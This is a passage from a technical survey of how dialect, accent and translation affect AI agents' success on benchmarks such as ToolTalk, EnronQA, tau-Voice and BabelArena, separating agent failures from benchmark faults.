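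The effect of dialect varied by model. On ToolTalk, Black South African English made no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's score but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 18 points. Kimi K2.6 showed no significant dialect effect on either benchmark where the researchers tested it, although its baseline success rate was lower on both. The agent that performs best on standard requests therefore isn't necessarily the one least affected by dialect.

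Some of the loss may come from rewording itself. The researchers also had a language model reword each request in a plain style. On ToolTalk, three kinds of plain rewrite changed success by −4.8 to +1.3 points. A fourth kind, which made requests more concise, lowered success by 9.0 points, slightly more than Singaporean English did.

On EnronQA, the system first searches for relevant emails and then answers from what it finds. Dialect lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on average but made the system miss the right email in only 0.9% more cases. Most of the drop therefore came after the search, when the model had the right email but still gave a wrong answer.

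### From whole conversations to single turns

ToolTalk is a teacher-forced test, which means that before each of the agent's turns, it replaces the earlier conversation with the correct version and resets the databases. If the agent emails the wrong person at its second turn, it begins its third as if it had emailed the right one. The 14.7-point loss for Indian English therefore can't come from errors that carry over to later turns.

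Even so, the chances of failure add up. The agent gets credit for a conversation only if it makes every required tool call and takes no incorrect action, so one bad turn is enough to fail. This is close to the p^n model, and we can run the model backwards to estimate how often a single turn goes right. The 50 conversations contain 194 user turns, or 3.88 each, which gives

0.527^(1/3.88) ≈ 0.85 for the original requests

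0.380^(1/3.88) ≈ 0.78 for Indian English

A gap of about 7 points per turn can thus produce a gap of almost 15 points per conversation. Given the confidence interval for the loss, accuracy per turn in Indian English could be between about 72% and 83%.

The calculation assumes that every conversation has the average number of turns, that all turns are equally hard, that success at each turn is independent of the others, and that dialect does the same harm each time. These assumptions are not exactly true. The average accuracy per turn on the original requests is below 85% if some conversations are harder throughout than others, and above 85% if turns within a conversation differ in difficulty. The figures are rough equivalents, which researchers could replace with measured ones by reporting the success of each turn.

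At these rates, the gap would be 7 points for one turn, 11 for two, 15 for four and 13 for eight. ToolTalk's conversations are already near the length at which the gap peaks. As long as the hazard ratio stays at its current value of about 1.5, the gap cannot rise much above 15 points, however many turns there are. If errors carried over from one turn to the next, the loss might be larger, or smaller if the agent noticed them and recovered.

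Comparing benchmarks doesn't show that extra turns make the disadvantage worse. The hazard ratio is higher on ToolTalk than on WorkBench's single instructions for Indian English (1.5 against 1.2), but lower for Singaporean English (1.3 against 1.8). The estimates are imprecise and the benchmarks use different scoring rules, so neither comparison is reliable.

### Requests with several parts

The comparison on EnronQA is better controlled. The researchers divided its questions into four sets of 100. One set was simple, and each of the others added one complication: several questions in one message, at least three linked steps of reasoning ("three-hop" questions), or a reference to earlier emails. They then counted how often rewriting a question turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

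| Kind of question | Plain rewrites | Dialect rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Refers to earlier emails | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Three-hop | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Several questions | 1.7% | 5.4% |

Rewriting questions in dialect turned right answers wrong about 1.7 times as often for three-hop and multi-part questions as for simple ones. Plain rewrites also did this more often for the harder questions, probably because the model is less consistent on them. After subtracting the rate for plain rewrites, the dialect effect is 2.9 points for simple questions, 4.2 for three-hop questions and 3.7 for multi-part ones, a weaker contrast than the uncorrected rates show. Each dialect figure is also based on only about 10 to 20 answers that became wrong, and the table excludes wrong answers that became right.

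The result fits the idea that dialect does more harm when there is more to interpret. It doesn't show that the harm grows over a run, because the model answers each question only once. The researchers identified three-hop questions partly by features of their wording, such as relative clauses and connecting words, so Multi-VALUE also has more grammar to change in these questions. Handa and Azad found no such pattern when they reworded questions within standard English.

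A customer who asks an agent for a refund, an exchange and a change of address in one message may be at greater risk than one who asks only for a refund. The longer request would be the cause, even though the task also has more steps.

### What synthetic dialect can show

With a program like Multi-VALUE, researchers can change only the grammar, and anyone can repeat the test. But the altered text may not resemble what people write. Chen and colleagues used the maximum *feature density*, so the program changed the grammar wherever its rules allowed. They call this a deliberate worst case and make no claims about actual speakers.

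Natural speech has far fewer of these features. In De Timmerman and colleagues' sample of 500 turns from conversations in African American English, a linguist looked for five well-known features, including habitual "be" and the missing "is". Each occurred in only 12 to 32 turns, so at most about one turn in five had any of them. Of 100 five-turn excerpts, 37 had none of the five. Counting more features would find more dialect, but still much less than a program produces when it applies every rule it can.

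A test with dialect in every message may make the disadvantage recur, and so compound, more often than it would in practice. If only one turn in each ToolTalk conversation contained Indian English features and the agent handled the others as well as standard English, success would fall from 52.7% to about 48% at the per-turn rates above. The gap would be 4 points instead of 15.

Synthetic dialect at maximum density can still understate the harm. Lin and colleagues found that even their most heavily altered rule-based text lowered scores less than the versions written by speakers. People also change phrasing that grammar rules don't cover. For instance, one writer changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up". Synthetic dialect can therefore overstate the harm from grammar and miss the harm from phrasing, so it could overstate or understate the total harm.

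Existing text by real speakers can make it hard to tell whether a model is reacting to dialect or tone. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a widely used set of tweets in African American English paired with standard versions. The writers of the standard versions had also made many of them more formal and removed swear words. Harvey and colleagues instead generated new dialect prompts to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects, and typing errors made the problem worse.

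A test of whether the gap grows would need dialect conversations of different lengths. *DialectLLM* (2026) provides synthetic conversations in nine varieties of English, with matching versions of one, two, four and eight turns. However, its benchmark measures whether models can identify the dialect and respond to it, not whether an agent completes a task.

### Speakers who switch

De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews where the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, since people may shift toward standard English with someone they don't know well. Their counts therefore come from fairly relaxed conversation, and a message to a company may contain even less dialect.

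Researchers can miss a gap when speakers switch to standard English. Lin and colleagues cite research indicating that poor performance pushes speakers of African American English to make this switch when they use language technology. If a customer rephrases a request in standard English after the agent misunderstands it, the task may succeed and the benchmark would then record no gap, even though the customer did extra work. The disadvantage would also shrink over the run, since later messages would be easier for the agent to read.

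Careful, formal English doesn't guarantee better service either. When Chen and colleagues made requests more formal, GPT-5.6 Terra's success fell by 13.9 points on ToolTalk and 12.2 points on WorkBench. The ToolTalk drop is about as large as the one for Indian English. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. A language model wrote the formal versions and often moved the request into a subordinate clause, so people's own formal messages might do less harm. Still, a customer who avoids dialect by writing very formally could run into this problem instead.

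### Accents

Voice agents have to cope with pronunciation as well. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, gave spoken versions of τ²-bench's tasks to agents from three companies. For the 114 shop tasks, they compared clear speech in American accents with the same conditions and a more diverse set of accents:

| Voice agent | American accents | Diverse accents | Change in points | Hazard ratio |
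|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 44% | −1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% | −11 | 1.5 |
| xAI | 48% | 30% | −18 | 1.6 |

The results differ too much between companies for the average loss of 10 points to mean much. With 114 tasks, a change in success rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the change for OpenAI's agent could be due to chance. For xAI's agent, adding background noise and interruptions to the accents raised success from 30% to 39%, which is hard to explain except as random variation or an odd interaction between conditions. The speech was also synthetic, and Ray and colleagues call their accent findings indicative rather than definitive.

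They also found that a small difficulty can ruin a whole task. Customers must identify themselves before the agent can help, and the agents often misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them out. A customer who can't get past this step can't complete any later ones, no matter how many remain.

If accents caused problems only at the identity check, the disadvantage would follow the flat pattern described earlier, and fixing that check would remove it. If the agent also misheard order numbers and addresses later in the call, each of those details would be another chance to fail, and the disadvantage would compound. Ray and colleagues' analysis of failures doesn't separate errors caused by accents from those caused by noise and interruptions, so we can't tell from it which pattern applies.

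## Separating agent failures from faults in the benchmark

An agent can fail a translated task because the translation introduced an error. Researchers make most multilingual agent benchmarks by running English ones through a translation model. If a product has one name in the translated request and another in the database, even a perfect agent may not find it. The English version doesn't have this mismatch, so the failure makes the language gap look larger.

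### Why translation faults can look like compounding

Longer tasks tend to contain more translated text, such as emails to search, products to compare and answers to match. If translation ruins 0.5% of these fields, and a single ruined field makes a task unsolvable, then a task with 40 fields has a 0.995^40, or about 82%, chance of remaining solvable. About 18% of such tasks would have no solution in the translated version.

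Now suppose the agent works equally well in both languages and completes 80% of intact tasks at every length:

| Translated fields | Broken tasks | Apparent gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 7.6 |
| 40 | 18.2% | 14.5 |
| 80 | 33.0% | 26.4 |

The apparent gap at 40 fields is seven times the gap at 5, though the agent treats both languages alike. This is the p^n model with fields instead of steps, so the logarithm of the ratio of success rates rises linearly from zero with the number of fields. An agent with a constant disadvantage in one language at every step would produce the same line, so success rates by task length can't distinguish agent failures from faults in the benchmark.

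Repeated runs can help distinguish agent failures from broken tasks, because a broken task fails every time, whereas an agent that is slightly worse at each step usually completes the task on some attempts.

The example also suggests another explanation for why performance in MAPS fell further when a larger share of the input was translated. More translated text gives the agent more to misread, but it also gives the translator more chances to make errors that break the task.

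Real faults tend to cluster, which reduces the effect. One bad product name may ruin dozens of fields but affect only the few tasks that involve that product.

### Names that don't match

Mismatched names are worth looking for first because a program can find many of them. Nguyen and colleagues checked their translated shop data and found that 2,849 of 14,890 items in customers' orders (19%) had names that didn't match the catalogue. They corrected the names in a later release, but their published results come from the uncorrected data.

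These mismatches don't seem to explain which languages did worse. Vietnamese had the most, at 28% of items, yet agents solved 91% of the Vietnamese shop tasks at least once, the highest share of the five languages. Filipino had the fewest, at 5%, and agents solved 85% of the Filipino tasks at least once. Agents may have avoided the problem by using product numbers, which the translation left unchanged.

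BabelFlow, the method behind *BabelArena*, aims to prevent such faults. A coding agent runs the English benchmark, lists all the text it uses and records which pieces have to match. It then sorts the text into three types:

- Tool names, ID numbers and dates stay exactly as they are.
- Instructions and descriptions get an ordinary translation.
- Names of products, cities and the like get one translation, which the system reuses everywhere.

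Three models, including the one behind the coding agent, then run the English and translated versions side by side. They check that the files are complete, names match, the meaning is the same, and identical actions have identical results. Human reviewers go through the flagged problems and send real ones back for correction. This repeats until no problems remain.

The researchers tested parts of the method on 40 tasks translated into Chinese:

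| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks that behave differently | Tokens used, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate each field separately | 20.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Reuse one translation per name | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
| Full method with checks and review | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.35 |

If each task had 40 fields, the 20% in the top row would correspond to a defect rate of 0.56% per field, close to the rate in the invented example. The improvement is large, but the sample of 40 tasks is small. The 2.5% is a single task, and finding no differences in behaviour is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. The test also covered only one language, which has plenty of text for training models.

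Searches can fail even when names are consistent. In BabelArena's shopping tasks, the search tool ranks products by the words they share with the query. In low-resource languages, 54% to 69% of searches returned nothing, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 17% in English. In one English run, Claude Opus 4.8 found the parka it needed by searching for "Himalayan". In Belarusian, it found the parka only at its 102nd tool call, after dozens of searches that returned nothing.

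Both runs succeeded, but the Belarusian one took 121 tool calls instead of 25. The language made the run longer, so sorting runs by their actual length would put more runs in low-resource languages among the long ones. Real shops may have search tools like this, so whether the tool counts as a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. The agent can also be at fault, as when Qwen 3.8 Max began a task in a Telugu shop by searching in English.

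Caciolai and colleagues found similar failures in Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese that could be attributed to either the agent or the benchmark. Of 939 tasks in these languages, 88 failed for reasons related to script. In 53 of these, the data used scripts inconsistently and the agent mishandled it, for example by searching for a name only in Chinese characters when the tool expected Latin letters. The team counted these as agent failures because a careful agent would have tried both forms.

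### Meanings that shift

A translation can read well but change the meaning of a task, which can make the task harder without making it impossible. One of the English tasks that Caciolai's team translated refers to calendar events "whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions used a word for job titles, so the agent looked for people with such jobs and failed every run. The Indonesian version had the same error, but the agent guessed the intended meaning and passed every run.

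Translation errors can also make the expected answer wrong. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) describes a task whose answer is CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba. The translation model turned it into the Arabic for "lion cub", so an agent that gave the right code would be marked wrong. Other answers need translating but are left in English. German chess players write the rook move "Rd5" as "Td5", because the German for rook is "Turm", and "Td5" would be marked wrong against an English answer key.

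Some faults make tasks easier and so hide part of a gap. In one German task, the translation model put the answer into the question, though it also wrote the text in Italian.

The choice of translation model also affects scores. Caciolai's team translated the same tasks with Gemma and with Qwen, then tested an agent from each family on both versions. Both agents scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's translations, which independent judge models had rated worse. Neither agent did noticeably better on translations by its own family's model.

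Tests of single answers have had the same problem. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined MGSM, a widely used set of maths problems in several languages. Models had seemed to do systematically worse on it outside English, but correcting the translations and the grading effectively eliminated the gap for the strongest models. MGSM is now easy for these models in every language, however, so they might still show a gap on harder problems.

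Unusually low scores reveal only some benchmark faults. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports four serious translation defects in a reasoning benchmark. One caused the only two scores of 0%, in Bengali and Chinese, but the other three were in languages with middling scores that did not look wrong. Comparing the numbers in each translation caught only some of the defects and wrongly flagged Bengali numerals.

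### Verifiers that are stricter in some languages

A verifier may reject correct work in one language and accept it in another. The original judge prompts for the phone benchmark contained only English examples, which could lead the judge model to reject a good reply in Hindi. Caciolai's team rewrote the prompts. To test the judge, they took runs that people had already graded in English and translated them into the other ten languages. A faithful translation shouldn't change the correct verdict, so any change in the judge's verdict suggests an error by the judge.

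For the 153 runs whose grade depended on the judge model, its agreement with the human verdicts ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Mandarin (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The judge was still stricter in some languages. It passed 66.7% of the English runs and 62.1% of the same runs in Hindi, while people had passed 65.4%. For these runs, the judge alone would create a gap of almost five points between English and Hindi. Its effect on the whole benchmark should be smaller, because fixed rules decide many of the other results.

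Agreement with human graders is also an imperfect standard, since the graders agreed only moderately with one another. In the runs that linguists read, the judge was sometimes plainly wrong. It failed a Spanish run for misspelling the name "Dupont", which the agent had spelled correctly. It also failed two Japanese runs for leaving out a currency unit but passed a third that left out the same unit.

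Fixed rules can also be unfair. The verifier counts the agent's changes to the phone's data and fails any run with more or fewer changes than the reference solution, even if the end state is right. An agent that forgets a guest, deletes the calendar event and recreates it correctly will fail. This matters for claims about compounding because the rule treats a repaired mistake as a permanent one. If an agent makes and repairs more mistakes in Japanese than in English, the rule will produce a gap between the languages, and long tasks give the agent more chances to repair mistakes.

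Claude's failure rate was 17.0 points higher outside English, and mismatches in the number of actions accounted for 10.6 of those points. Some of the extra actions did damage, such as deleting the wrong contact, and others were harmless corrections, but the overall results don't separate the two. Final-state scoring, as in τ-bench, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the steps the agent took.

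### Simulated users that make more mistakes

A simulated user may perform worse in languages other than English, as it may with dialects. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model review conversations between a GPT-5-mini agent and a simulated customer played by Qwen3-235B. The table shows how often the agent and the customer each made at least one error that the reviewing model considered critical. The ranges cover the five languages other than English.

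| | English | Conversation translated | Everything translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 21.0% | 22.2–28.1% | 23.1–30.8% |
| Agent | 38.3% | 39.8–47.7% | 41.5–52.1% |

At the top of the range, the simulated user made critical errors in almost 10% more of the conversations than in English. If each of these extra errors had turned a success into a failure, they could account for most of the 11-point drop in average success between the English and fully translated settings.

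The true effect is probably much smaller. The "critical" category combines errors that hindered the agent, such as giving it wrong information, with errors that helped it, such as revealing something the customer shouldn't have known. Many of the conversations might have failed even without these errors. But simulated users can make a new error at every turn, so even a small difference in error rates between languages could produce a gap that grows with the length of the conversation.

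### Runs that end too early

The last source of false gaps affects long runs most directly. The same content often takes up more of a model's context window in some languages than in others. Caciolai's team first gave the open-weight models a limit of 131,000 tokens (the units of text that models read), which cut off up to 20% of runs in Mandarin, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. The researchers then used a larger limit to rescore the runs that had failed only because they were cut off. Otherwise, the gap would have appeared to grow with length, because longer runs are more likely to reach the limit.

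Technical failures can also be unevenly distributed. About 8.5% of Claude's runs on the phone benchmark crashed or ended without a valid grade, and these were concentrated in particular combinations of language and task type. Removing these runs changed the researchers' earlier estimates more than any other correction. Step limits have a similar effect. Of the 144 failed telecom runs that Nguyen and colleagues inspected by hand, 21 had ended early because of tool errors or step limits.

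### What happens when people correct the translations

Kim and colleagues tested how much these faults matter by correcting the tasks and running the agents again. They used the part of MAPS that came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files or calculations. They worked on 165 tasks in each of five languages: Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

Simple programs first checked that each text was in the right language, kept its numbers and web addresses, and didn't give away the answer. Language models then checked one narrow point at a time, such as whether the question and expected answer still matched. Finally, bilingual linguists corrected the tasks, and a second linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed their work. Depending on the language, they changed between 81% and 100% of the tasks.

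The paper's abstract says that success rates rose by "up to 32.7%" and came within 3.1% of English in the best case. Both figures are percentage points. The largest gain was in Hindi, where Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its success rate, from 29.7% to 62.4%. The smallest gap was in German, where GPT-5.4 reached 63.6%, compared with 66.7% in English. With 165 tasks, a difference of 3.1 points could easily be due to chance.

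The averages for the three agents in the study are more informative than these extremes. Their average success rate in English was 73.3%.

| Language | Before correction | After correction | Gain in points | Remaining gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.9% | 49.5% | 16.6 | 23.8 |
| German | 48.9% | 65.7% | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Hindi | 34.2% | 62.0% | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| Korean | 33.7% | 62.0% | 28.3 | 11.3 |
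| Portuguese | 48.3% | 62.2% | 13.9 | 11.1 |

The corrections cut the gap across the five languages from about 34 points to 13, or by around 60%. Not all of this improvement came from repairing faults, because the linguists also adapted tasks to local life. For instance, they took a question about returning bottles on an American road trip and set it in Korea, with local roads, units and recycling rewards. Such changes may have made some tasks easier or harder than the English originals.

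Correcting mismatches between the question and answer had the strongest link to changed results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, results switched between right and wrong after correction on 67.9% of tasks with a mismatch, compared with 40.6% of tasks with awkward wording. Many tasks had several problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each correction.

### What caused each failure

Caciolai and colleagues instead looked for the cause of each failure in a sample of Claude Opus 4.7's runs. A language model compared each failed run with a successful English run of the same task. It attributed the failure to the verifier if the agent had taken the right action and the verifier had rejected it, to the translation if the translation had changed what the right action was, and to the agent if the task was sound and the agent still went wrong.

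| Cause | Tasks that always failed in the other language | Tasks that sometimes succeeded | Whole gap, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 33% | 75% | 55.4% (50.3–60.7) |
| Translation | 59% | 12% | 34.5% (29.5–39.1) |
| Verifier | 8% | 13% | 10.1% (7.1–13.5) |

The first two columns differ because a serious translation defect affects every run, while an agent's mistakes vary from run to run. A task that fails every time therefore suggests a translation defect, and one that sometimes succeeds suggests an agent error. This isn't conclusive, since the agent caused a third of the consistent failures. Researchers who study only consistent failures, which are the easiest to spot, would blame translation for most of the gap. Caciolai's team avoided this by weighting each type of task by its true number of failed runs.

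Applying these shares to Claude's 14-point gap on single runs attributes about 8 points to the agent, 5 to translation and 1 to the verifier.

The team also estimated that translation made only 6.4% of all task and language pairs impossible. This is compatible with a 34.5% share of the gap, because most of the affected tasks were ones that Claude always solved in English. The 6.4% doesn't include defects that only make a task harder, which also occur, as the 12% in the middle column shows.

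Five linguists checked a sample of the labels in seven languages. They saw the original task, its translation, the expected answer, the agent's answer and any explanation from the judge, and confirmed or rejected each label. They confirmed 128 (91%) of the 140 labels they could decide on. In Japanese they confirmed only 15 of 22, and attributed several failures to the translation instead of the agent. The linguists could see the label they were checking, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

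The agent's share of failures may also be somewhat too high because the labelling scheme counts extra actions as agent errors, including harmless corrections that the verifier shouldn't have penalised.

### Where the two studies agree

Kim and colleagues' corrections removed about 60% of the gap, while Caciolai's team attributed about 45% to translation and the verifier. The difference is unsurprising because Kim and colleagues started from weaker translations and also adapted the content, whereas Caciolai's team had used a table of agreed names to keep their translations consistent. The studies also used different tasks, agents and languages.

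Both studies found that faults in the benchmark produce a large part of the measured gap, and that a substantial gap remains without them. Both also found a large translation problem in Hindi. It accounted for 48% of Claude's Hindi gap on the phone benchmark, though that estimate rests on about 15 tasks. Both suggest that polishing the style of the translations does little. When Caciolai's team had a second model edit the translations, it made mostly stylistic changes and didn't measurably improve their quality.

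Neither study reports whether faults were more common in longer tasks. Until someone measures this, a gap that widens with task length on a translated benchmark could come from the agent, the translation or both.

### A checklist

- Carry out the reference solution in every language version and confirm that it passes.
- Read the tasks that always fail in one language but succeed in English before reading other failures.
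- Give the judge translated copies of the same runs and compare its pass rates.
- Check whether the verifier fails runs in which the agent repaired its own mistake.
- Count simulated users' errors in each language, separating those that helped the agent from those that hindered it.
- Report how many runs ended early in each language, and repeat them with a higher limit.
- Record the number of translated fields in each task, to test whether the gap follows the fields or the steps.

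## Tracing where in a run the gap opens

If a language gap remains after researchers correct a benchmark's faults, they can't tell from the final scores whether the agent misread the opening request or fell behind later in the run. To find out, they have to read the run logs, which record every message, tool call and tool result.

A failure often becomes visible long after its cause. In the keyboard exchange, the error appeared five steps after the mistake that caused it. For the customer who wrote "my item", the cause would be a misread word in the first message, but anyone who labelled that run by its error message would record a late tool failure.

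A more reliable method is to compare the failed run with a successful English run of the same task and look for the first difference that matters. The reader can then check whether the agent's plan would have satisfied the request if every later step had gone perfectly. If not, the run went wrong at the start. Otherwise, the reader looks for the step after which the run could no longer succeed.

The figure to compare at each stage is the hazard, meaning the share of runs still on track that fail there, rather than the stage's share of all failures. Suppose each of two groups has 100 runs. In the reference group, 10 runs fail because of a bad plan, and 45 of the other 90 fail later. In the other group, 50 fail because of a bad plan, and 25 of the other 50 fail later. Late failures are 82% of all failures in the reference group but only 33% in the other group, which makes the later steps look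 safer for the other group. But in both groups, half of the runs with a sound plan fail later.

### The first plan

*An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) studies OWL, a system that divides work among several agents. A planner breaks the request into subtasks, and a coordinator assigns them to agents that search the web, read documents or write code. The researchers gave the system 165 GAIA questions in eleven languages. They used Google's translation service to translate the questions into six of these languages, including Igbo, Yoruba and Kyrgyz.

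They define a planning failure much as above, as a plan that would not satisfy the request even if the system carried it out correctly. From 80 cases in which an agent succeeded in English and failed in another language, they identified five types:

- **Entity:** the plan pursues the wrong person, place or document. One Igbo question concerned an article in the field of physics and society, but the plan looked for a paper on ethical criteria for autonomous machines.
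- **Source:** the plan uses the wrong file or the wrong part of a page. In an Arabic run, the planner miscopied the name of a spreadsheet, so the file could not be opened.
- **Time:** the plan changes or drops a date. A Yoruba question compared a restaurant's menus on March 22 and April 21, but the plan used April 20.
- **Operation:** the plan follows the wrong sequence of steps or pursues the wrong goal. A Kyrgyz question asked who was prime minister, in April 1977, of the first place named in the Book of Esther. The plan searched the Book of Esther for a prime minister.
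- **Answer format:** the content is right but the form is wrong, as in "Berkshire 2-8-4 steam locomotive" where the expected answer was "Berkshire".

A language model then assigned each failed run in seven languages to one of these types or to "other", which includes runs that went wrong after a sound plan. Operation errors increased the most. They rose from 9 in English to 63 in Igbo for GPT-5-mini, from 15 to 105 for Mistral Large 3, and from 9 to 93 for Qwen3-VL. "Other" failures fell from 74 to 35, from 73 to 4, and from 93 to 9 for the same three models, respectively.

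Fewer Igbo runs reached the later steps with a sound plan, so that fall doesn't mean those steps went better in Igbo. The table below uses the counts to make a fairer comparison. "Plan" is the share of all tasks that failed because of an entity, source, time or operation error. "Later" is the share of the remaining tasks that failed for any other reason, including answer format.

| | GPT-5-mini: plan | GPT-5-mini: later | Mistral: plan | Mistral: later | Qwen: plan | Qwen: later |
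|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6% | 58% | 13% | 65% | 7% | 68% |
| Hindi | 17% | 67% | 21% | 65% | 13% | 69% |
| Kyrgyz | 24% | 66% | 45% | 68% | 42% | 74% |
| Igbo | 50% | 63% | 84% | 54% | 81% | 52% |

In Igbo, almost the whole gap opens in the plan. Plan errors are 6 to 12 times as common as in English, while later failures are about as common or less common. This is close to the flat pattern described earlier.

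By contrast, GPT-5-mini's later failures rise from 58% in English to 67% in Hindi, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two languages on a logarithmic scale. But each figure is based on about 140 to 155 tasks, so a nine-point difference could be due to chance.

The table probably overstates the role of the plan. The few Igbo tasks with a sound plan are probably the easier ones, which would make the later steps look more reliable than they are. The judging model also received only the plan and the final answer, not the steps between them, so it would have missed a later mistake in a run that already had a bad plan. Some of the "plan errors" may be translation errors, since a planner can't recover a detail that the translation dropped. When people checked 117 of the labels on Mistral's runs, they agreed with 104. Agreement was lowest for operation errors, at 83%.

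### Giving the planner a structured request

Pahuja and colleagues also tried to prevent these failures. Before planning, the same model filled in a short form in English listing the request's entities, dates, sources, operations and type of answer. The planner and the other agents then received both the form and the original request.

The form raised GPT-5-mini's average success across the eleven languages from 24.9% to 30.5%. But it also helped in English, so it did much less for the gap. This table compares English with the average of the other languages tested for each model:

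| | Gap without the form | Gap with the form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (ten other languages) | 15.3 points | 14.5 points |
| Mistral Large 3 (six other languages) | 11.1 points | 15.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL (six other languages) | 11.4 points | 11.5 points |

In a repeat of the GPT-5-mini test, the gap with the form was 12.2 points. The form therefore improved the system in most languages without reliably narrowing the gap, probably because the model that fills in the form itself has trouble with the language. If it misreads an Igbo request, it writes the misreading into the form, and every later agent works from it.

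The benefit also shrank as tasks got longer. GAIA has three difficulty levels, whose reference solutions average 5.5, 7.5 and 13.0 steps. Across the three models, the form raised success by 9 points at the first level and 5 at the second, but did not raise it at the third. Planning errors made up the same share of failures at the second and third levels, so Pahuja and colleagues suggest that long tasks gave the agents more chances to fail after a good start.

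For example, if the form fixes 20 plans out of 100, it adds 9 successes when the rest of the task goes right 45% of the time, but only 2 when the rest goes right 10% of the time. Likewise, harm at the start removes fewer successes when the rest of the task is less likely to go right, which is why the gap in points shrinks on longer tasks in the flat pattern. The evidence is thin, though, because the third level has only 26 tasks per language, and they are harder in other ways too.

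### Actions and replies

On the phone benchmark, the gap seems at first to open much later. Caciolai and colleagues recorded the first check that each failed run did not pass. They then calculated each kind of failure as a share of all runs. As a share of failures, the mix looked the same in every language, which hid the increase. The table shows how many more runs failed each check outside English, in percentage points:

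| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of actions | 10.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Text of the reply | 6.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Quantities | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Categories, such as who attends an event | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| All failures | 17.0 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

The actions in the first row are calls that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a contact. Agents usually take them after searching for information, so the results might suggest that agents read the request correctly and make mistakes near the end.

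But the order of the checks is not the order of events in the run. One task asks the agent to "delete my contact from the US" when the user has two such contacts. In English, the singular shows that something is wrong, and the agent asked which contact to delete. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, the wording could refer to one contact or several, and the agent deleted both. The verifier records a wrong number of actions, although the run went wrong at the request. (The linguists who read these runs classed the lost cue as a translation defect.)

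All three agents also spent a larger share of their tool calls on reading and a smaller share on changing state. The share of state-changing calls fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi. Caciolai and colleagues describe this as searching longer and committing later and less decisively.

GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls outside English than on the same tasks in English, so it made roughly 12% more state-changing calls even though these were a smaller share of the total. The extra calls don't explain its failures, because it added slightly more on tasks where it kept its accuracy (6.5) than on tasks where it lost accuracy (4.8).

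Claude showed the opposite pattern. On tasks where its accuracy dropped, it made 11.0 fewer calls than in English, and on the others it made 3.6 more. Caciolai and colleagues read this as giving up early. The pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which more steps bring more errors. It is also another reason not to sort runs by the number of steps the agent took, because if failing runs stop early, the gap will look largest among short runs, whatever the length of the task.

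The researchers divided runs into thirds to see how much the choice of tools differed from that in English runs. They used a measure that is 0 when two sets of choices have the same proportions and 1 when they have nothing in common. It was 0.09 to 0.12 for whole runs of the same task and 0.17 to 0.22 within matching thirds. The figures for thirds combine all three, so they don't show whether the difference grows toward the end. Chance also raises them, because even two English runs of the same task would differ somewhat and a third of a run contains fewer calls to compare.

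### Loops and missed actions

*BabelArena* used a language model to label one main error in each of 1,600 failed runs on its booking and ordering tasks, 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong or incomplete final answers were the most common error in every language. Thai and Tamil had larger shares of tool-use errors and of control-flow errors, especially loops in which the agent repeated steps without progress. Tamil had the most errors directly related to language, such as arguments in the wrong language.

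These are shares of failed runs, not of all runs, so they probably understate the difference in how often agents looped. Agents failed more often in lower-resource languages across the whole benchmark. If that also holds for Thai and Tamil on these tasks, loops made up a larger share of a larger number of failures, so they were also more common among all runs. The smaller share of wrong answers is ambiguous because the total number of wrong answers could still be higher.

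We would expect loops if problems build up during a run, but loops can also start with the first search. For example, an agent that misunderstands a product name may repeat a query that can't succeed twenty times. The labelling model had to pick the error that most directly caused the failure, which might not be the earliest one.

Nguyen and colleagues counted errors per 100 agent turns, which avoids the problem with shares. When everything was in another language, GPT-5-mini left out required actions and broke guidelines about 1.3 times as often per turn as in English. That is close to the hazard ratio of about 1.4 implied by the average success rates in that setting. The higher error rate could therefore account for most of the gap, even if the ratio between languages stayed the same throughout the run.

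The match is only suggestive, because the error counts come from one agent, the success rates come from three, and many of the errors did no lasting harm. The reviewing model also recorded the turn of each error, so plotting errors by turn for each language would show directly whether the ratio between languages rises during a conversation.

### Drifting into another language

Using a language-detection program, Nguyen and colleagues found that the agent wrote in the wrong language, usually English, more often as a conversation went on. Wrong-language turns rose to about 12% of the agent's later turns when only the conversation was in another language, and to about 7% in the fully translated setting. The correlations between a turn's position and the share of turns in the wrong language were about 0.65 and 0.73, respectively.

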